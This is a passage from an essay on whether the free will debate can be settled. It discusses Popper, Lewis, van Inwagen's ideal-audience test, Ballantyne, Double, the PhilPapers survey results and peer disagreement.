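*Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) describes Popper's separate arguments against a bolder form of determinism. He argued that nobody inside the world could completely predict the growth of knowledge. Anyone who could work out today exactly what physicists will discover next year would already have made the discovery. He also argued that the world need not be deterministic just because a theory like Newton's appears to be. The argument about knowledge is a reason to doubt that people could predict everything, but determinism could be true even if nobody could work out what the past and the laws have fixed.

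Calling the other positions in the debate "irrefutable" is too simple. Compatibilists claim that a person whose choices the past had fixed could still be free, not that something undiscovered exists. Their opponents challenge this claim with imaginary cases and moral arguments, some of which are better than others. Lehrer, for example, challenged Moore's view without an experiment.

Popper's advice to judge theories by how well they solve their problems is useful here. Hume's definition of liberty does quite well by that standard when the problem is how we can reasonably blame people while relying on them to behave predictably. It does badly when the problem is Reid's worry that a man doesn't deserve blame for a constitution he didn't make. But philosophers who disagree about which of these is the problem of free will can't use Popper's advice to decide that.

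### The price of a theory

Lewis similarly wrote that philosophical theories are never refuted conclusively, "or hardly ever", and mentioned Kurt Gödel and Edmund Gettier as possible exceptions. In 1963 Gettier convinced nearly all philosophers that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. For instance, someone who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but she doesn't know what time it is.

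Lewis thought that an argument usually shows a theory's disadvantages. Nolan, in *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, explains that disagreeing with what we believed before counts against a theory, while being clear, economical and systematic counts in its favor. Lewis held that there are countless other worlds as real as ours, one for every way that a world could be. He admitted that this severely contradicted common sense, but thought the theoretical benefits outweighed that. He also accepted that he had to show that a less extravagant theory could not offer the same benefits.

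Every position on free will requires accepting something that is hard to believe. Lewis has to say that James was able to do something he would have done only if a law of nature had been broken. A libertarian has to say that a choice can be under someone's control even though nothing settled it in advance. A free will sceptic has to say that nobody has ever deserved blame in the basic sense, including people who committed terrible crimes for fun.

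People can understand exactly what a theory commits them to and still disagree about whether to accept it. Van Inwagen, quoted in a review of his collection *Thinking about Free Will*, considers Lewis's paper on breaking the laws the finest essay ever written in defence of compatibilism, and possibly the finest on any aspect of the free will problem, yet he remains an incompatibilist. Hume's explanation, that the disputants attach different ideas to their words, seems a poor one for a disagreement between two people who read each other this carefully.

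Part of the explanation may be that they started with different opinions. Nolan points out that on Lewis's preferred account of rational belief, two people can begin with different degrees of confidence, respond reasonably to the same evidence, and never converge. Suppose Ann and Ben both think that an argument as persuasive as van Inwagen's is four times as likely to exist if incompatibilism is true as if it is false. Ann began at 50% confidence in incompatibilism, so by Bayes's theorem she should move to 80%. Ben began at 10%, so he should move to about 31%, which leaves him a compatibilist even though he and Ann agree about how strong the argument is.

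Lewis did think that no theory may reject certain common-sense beliefs, such as that we know a great deal, because they are more certain than the premises of any philosophical argument against them. He called these Moorean facts, after G. E. Moore. If it is a Moorean fact that some things are somebody's fault, then anyone who concludes that nothing is anyone's fault must have made a mistake, even if we can't find it. Nolan doubts that anything interesting is quite so certain. He would give common sense a lot of weight in choosing between theories, but would leave all of it open to argument. This seems the better policy for free will, because people have been very confident about blame before, as when courts in parts of early modern Europe tried pigs for murder, and later changed their minds.

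### An ideal audience

Van Inwagen, in trying to say what makes a philosophical argument succeed, first considered requiring that it convert any rational person. According to Ballantyne, van Inwagen once believed that Church's claim about effective calculability could meet this standard. He gave up the example after learning that László Kalmár doubted the claim, because he was unwilling to call Kalmár mad or irrational.

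A second possibility is that an argument succeeds if it would win over an opponent. *Evil and Philosophical Failure*, a draft by John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, illustrates this with a compatibilist and an incompatibilist who each try to convert the other under ideal conditions. Van Inwagen thinks this standard is also too strict, because a determined opponent, however rational, can resist any philosophical argument.

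The test he settled on judges an argument by its effect on the audience of a debate, not on the opponents. A review of his book *The Problem of Evil* describes it as an ideal debate in front of "ideal agnostics", who start with no leaning towards either answer. One speaker presents the argument as well as anyone could, and a critic points out every weakness, with no time limit. The argument succeeds if the audience ends up accepting its conclusion.

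Van Inwagen says he knows of no argument that would convert an ideal audience to a substantive philosophical thesis in a debate, and he would count both compatibilism and incompatibilism as substantive. Nobody can hold such a debate, so he relies on how real philosophers respond to arguments. He reasons that if a well-known argument could convert an ideal audience, its conclusion would probably have won over far more philosophers than any substantive thesis has.

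Ballantyne is unsure about this kind of inference. Philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand, partly because people often state them in vague language, and philosophers may not be experts about which substantive theses are true. So there could be a conclusive argument that many philosophers fail to accept. This doubt is reasonable for free will, since philosophers still disagree about what "able" means in one of the best-known arguments.

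In *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object to this test because, for the very best arguments, there could be no ideal agnostics. The coin example illustrates the problem. An ideally rational person who understood the original Beta might see at once that it was invalid. Nobody could then be both ideally rational and undecided about Beta, so McKay and Johnson's excellent argument would have no audience to convert. *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* (2017) defends van Inwagen against this objection. One natural repair would be to choose an audience that is fair and patient but hasn't yet thought about the question.

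Fischer and Tognazzini (2007) argue in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* that the test is too stringent. The case of Ann and Ben suggests one reason to agree. An argument that raises an ideal audience's confidence from 50% to 70% can fail the test, because the audience may still not believe the conclusion. An argument that leaves everyone at 50% also fails, but the difference between the two would matter to anyone who has to decide how to treat offenders.

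Van Inwagen's result is also hard to reconcile with his own belief in incompatibilism. If no argument for incompatibilism would persuade a fair-minded agnostic, then either he has a reason for believing it that he can't put into an argument, or perhaps he should be an agnostic too.

### Borrowing proofs from the sciences

Ballantyne himself calls an argument knockdown if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that they had, would be strongly irrational not to accept it. This definition doesn't depend on whom the argument persuades. The condition about doubt covers a person who understands a proof but has good evidence that she has just eaten peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus. She can reasonably hold back from accepting the proof, even though there is nothing wrong with it.

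Van Inwagen thinks there are conclusive arguments in geology and history but none for substantive theses in philosophy. Ballantyne replies that established facts in other fields have philosophical consequences. Astronomers have established that the earth rotates, so something moves, which the ancient philosopher Zeno denied. Historians know that the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world did not begin five minutes ago. If the arguments for these facts are conclusive, the arguments for their consequences seem to be conclusive too.

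Ballantyne says philosophers should be delighted if some of their theses are as well supported as the results of astronomy. This answers the possible objection that philosophers apply stricter standards, by which nobody has established even that the earth rotates.

This is a good reply, and physicists could in principle settle whether determinism is true in the same way. Ballantyne mentions that the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics conflicts with some forms of determinism, so physicists would refute those forms if they established that interpretation. They have not yet ruled out the deterministic alternatives.

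It is much harder to find an established fact from which compatibilism or incompatibilism follows. A compatibilist might start from the fact that Sally signed a contract of her own free will and infer that somebody has free will. But van Inwagen would reply that "of her own free will" here means only that nobody threatened her. The inference from "the earth rotates" to "something moves" works because "moves" has the same meaning for the astronomer and the philosopher. In Sally's case, the two sides disagree about whether "free will" has the same meaning in the fact and in the conclusion.

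### Is there a fact to find?

Richard Double thinks the search for a proof is hopeless for a deeper reason. In *Metaphilosophy and Free Will* (1996), he argues that which theory of free will people accept depends on what they want philosophy to do. Some want the most accurate picture of the world, and they may decide that nobody deserves praise or blame. Others want philosophy to improve people's lives, to support beliefs they already hold about morality or religion, or to provide interesting conversation. A reformer might keep or reject the belief in free will depending on how it affects prisoners. Someone who wants to support ordinary morality will probably accept a modest definition of free will.

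Double argues that none of these aims is the correct one, since they depend on what people desire. He concludes that no theory of free will can be objectively better than its rivals, and that there is no fact about who is free.

*Why the Free Will Debate Never Ends*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, defends the milder view that choosing between two descriptions of human freedom is a question of what we value when neither is objectively wrong. But it also rejects as false the claim that people have no free will, because they have at least one kind worth the name. It compares "free will" with "terrorism". We can discuss who bombed whom, and whether they were justified, without using the word "terrorism", but it doesn't follow that there are no terrorists.

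Double's description of philosophers is plausible, and it fits Dennett and Caruso, who want different things from the concept of desert. But his conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient has a tumour, and the patient's brother wants to be reassured. Their different aims may lead them to different verdicts, but the patient still either has a tumour or doesn't. Similarly, whether a thief deserves to suffer is a separate question from whether it is useful to say so, and we can try to answer both.

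Double could reply that doctors have an agreed way of finding tumours, whereas philosophers who all want an accurate picture of the world still disagree about how much weight to give common sense. That is true, but it shows only that philosophers lack an agreed method. Popper's point about determinism applies here. The past and the laws of nature either fixed James's walk or did not, though nobody may ever be able to show which.

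Whether there is a fact about desert is less clear, because some philosophers think there are no moral facts at all. Double is one of them, and in *The Non-Reality of Free Will* (1991) he had already argued that judgements about freedom and responsibility are subjective in much the way that moral judgements are. If he is right about morality, there is no fact about whether anyone has basic desert. But then there is also no fact about whether torture is wrong, so the problem would not be specific to free will or come from the aims of philosophers. Someone who believes in moral facts has no reason yet to deny that there is one about basic desert.

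### What the majority believes

David Bourget and Chalmers have polled philosophers twice, in the PhilPapers surveys. In 2009 they invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 931 replied. In 2020 they invited 7,685 from a much wider range of departments, and 1,785 replied. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each view of free will.

| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
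| Compatibilism | 59% | 59% |
| Libertarianism | 14% | 19% |
| No free will | 12% | 11% |

Most of the others were undecided, rejected the question or preferred some other answer. The share of compatibilists changed little between the two surveys. The share of libertarians rose, but this doesn't show that philosophers changed their minds, since the surveys covered different groups of people.

If a thousand people each had a 59% chance of being right and made up their minds independently, the majority would almost certainly be right. But philosophers teach one another and read many of the same papers, so their judgments aren't independent. In the 2009 survey, libertarians were much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, so some of them probably brought their view of free will from outside the debate. The Philosophers' Magazine mentions a study in which extraversion helped predict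 whether people had compatibilist intuitions. None of this shows that either side is wrong, but it makes a majority weaker evidence than it would be if philosophers had judged independently.

We can't check how reliable philosophers are on questions like free will. We trust a majority of doctors about a diagnosis partly because patients later recover or die, and we can see how often the doctors were right. No similar outcome shows whether philosophers are right about compatibilism.

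Another difficulty is that the survey asked about free will without defining it. Dennett would count as a compatibilist in the table and Caruso would belong in the last row, though both reject basic desert. So we can't infer from the figures that 59% of philosophers think a person could have basic desert in a deterministic world. The surveys are good evidence that most philosophers find compatibilism credible on some understanding of "free will", but weak evidence about any particular claim that compatibilists make.

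### Disagreeing with people who know as much as you do

In his essay *Quam Dilecta*, excerpted in the collection *quotes disagreement*, Peter van Inwagen asks how he can be justified in believing that free will is incompatible with determinism when philosophers as intelligent and well informed as he is, such as David Lewis, disagree. His best guess is that he has some insight that he can't communicate to Lewis. But Lewis could have said the same about himself, and an outsider would have no way of telling which of them had the insight.

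David Christensen's example of a restaurant bill suggests we should be much less confident when equally well-placed people disagree with us. Two friends who have often split bills in their heads, and are equally good at it, work out what each person owes. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Before they check, neither should be at all sure of being right. On this view, if you are 90% confident in incompatibilism and an equally well-placed philosopher is only 10% confident, you should both move to somewhere near 50%.

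Kelly objects that this ignores the two people's original reasons. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, they are not in the same position, even if neither can tell. Likewise, someone who has assessed the arguments about free will correctly may be entitled to more confidence than someone who has assessed them badly. Even if Kelly is right, this does little to help a person work out whether she is the one who made the mistake.

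The friends with the restaurant bill can use a calculator and their track records to judge who is right. Two philosophers who disagree about compatibilism have no such check, and they usually disagree about related matters too, such as what "able" means and whether some blame needs no further justification. Each may therefore doubt that the other is equally likely to be right. But that doubt would rest on more of her own disputed opinions, so it shouldn't restore much of her confidence.

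Disagreement should lower our confidence in some beliefs more than others. Almost nobody who has looked at Hausmann's proof disputes its logic, and almost everyone accepts that the coin refuted the original Beta, so we can be confident of both. But careful people have disagreed for centuries about whether anyone could deserve to suffer for a decision that the past had fixed, so it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably be 95% sure of the answer.

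That uncertainty may matter in court. Double accused libertarians of being hard-hearted if they admit there is little evidence for the freedom they believe in and still think people deserve punishment because of it. Caruso argues more generally that anyone who wants to harm another person needs a strong justification, and that basic desert is too doubtful to provide one. This is a good argument against punishing someone only because he deserves it. It has much less force against Dennett, who would punish the thief to maintain a useful system of rules. A judge who is undecided about free will could reject desert as a reason for prison and still have to consider whether prison is needed to maintain those rules.
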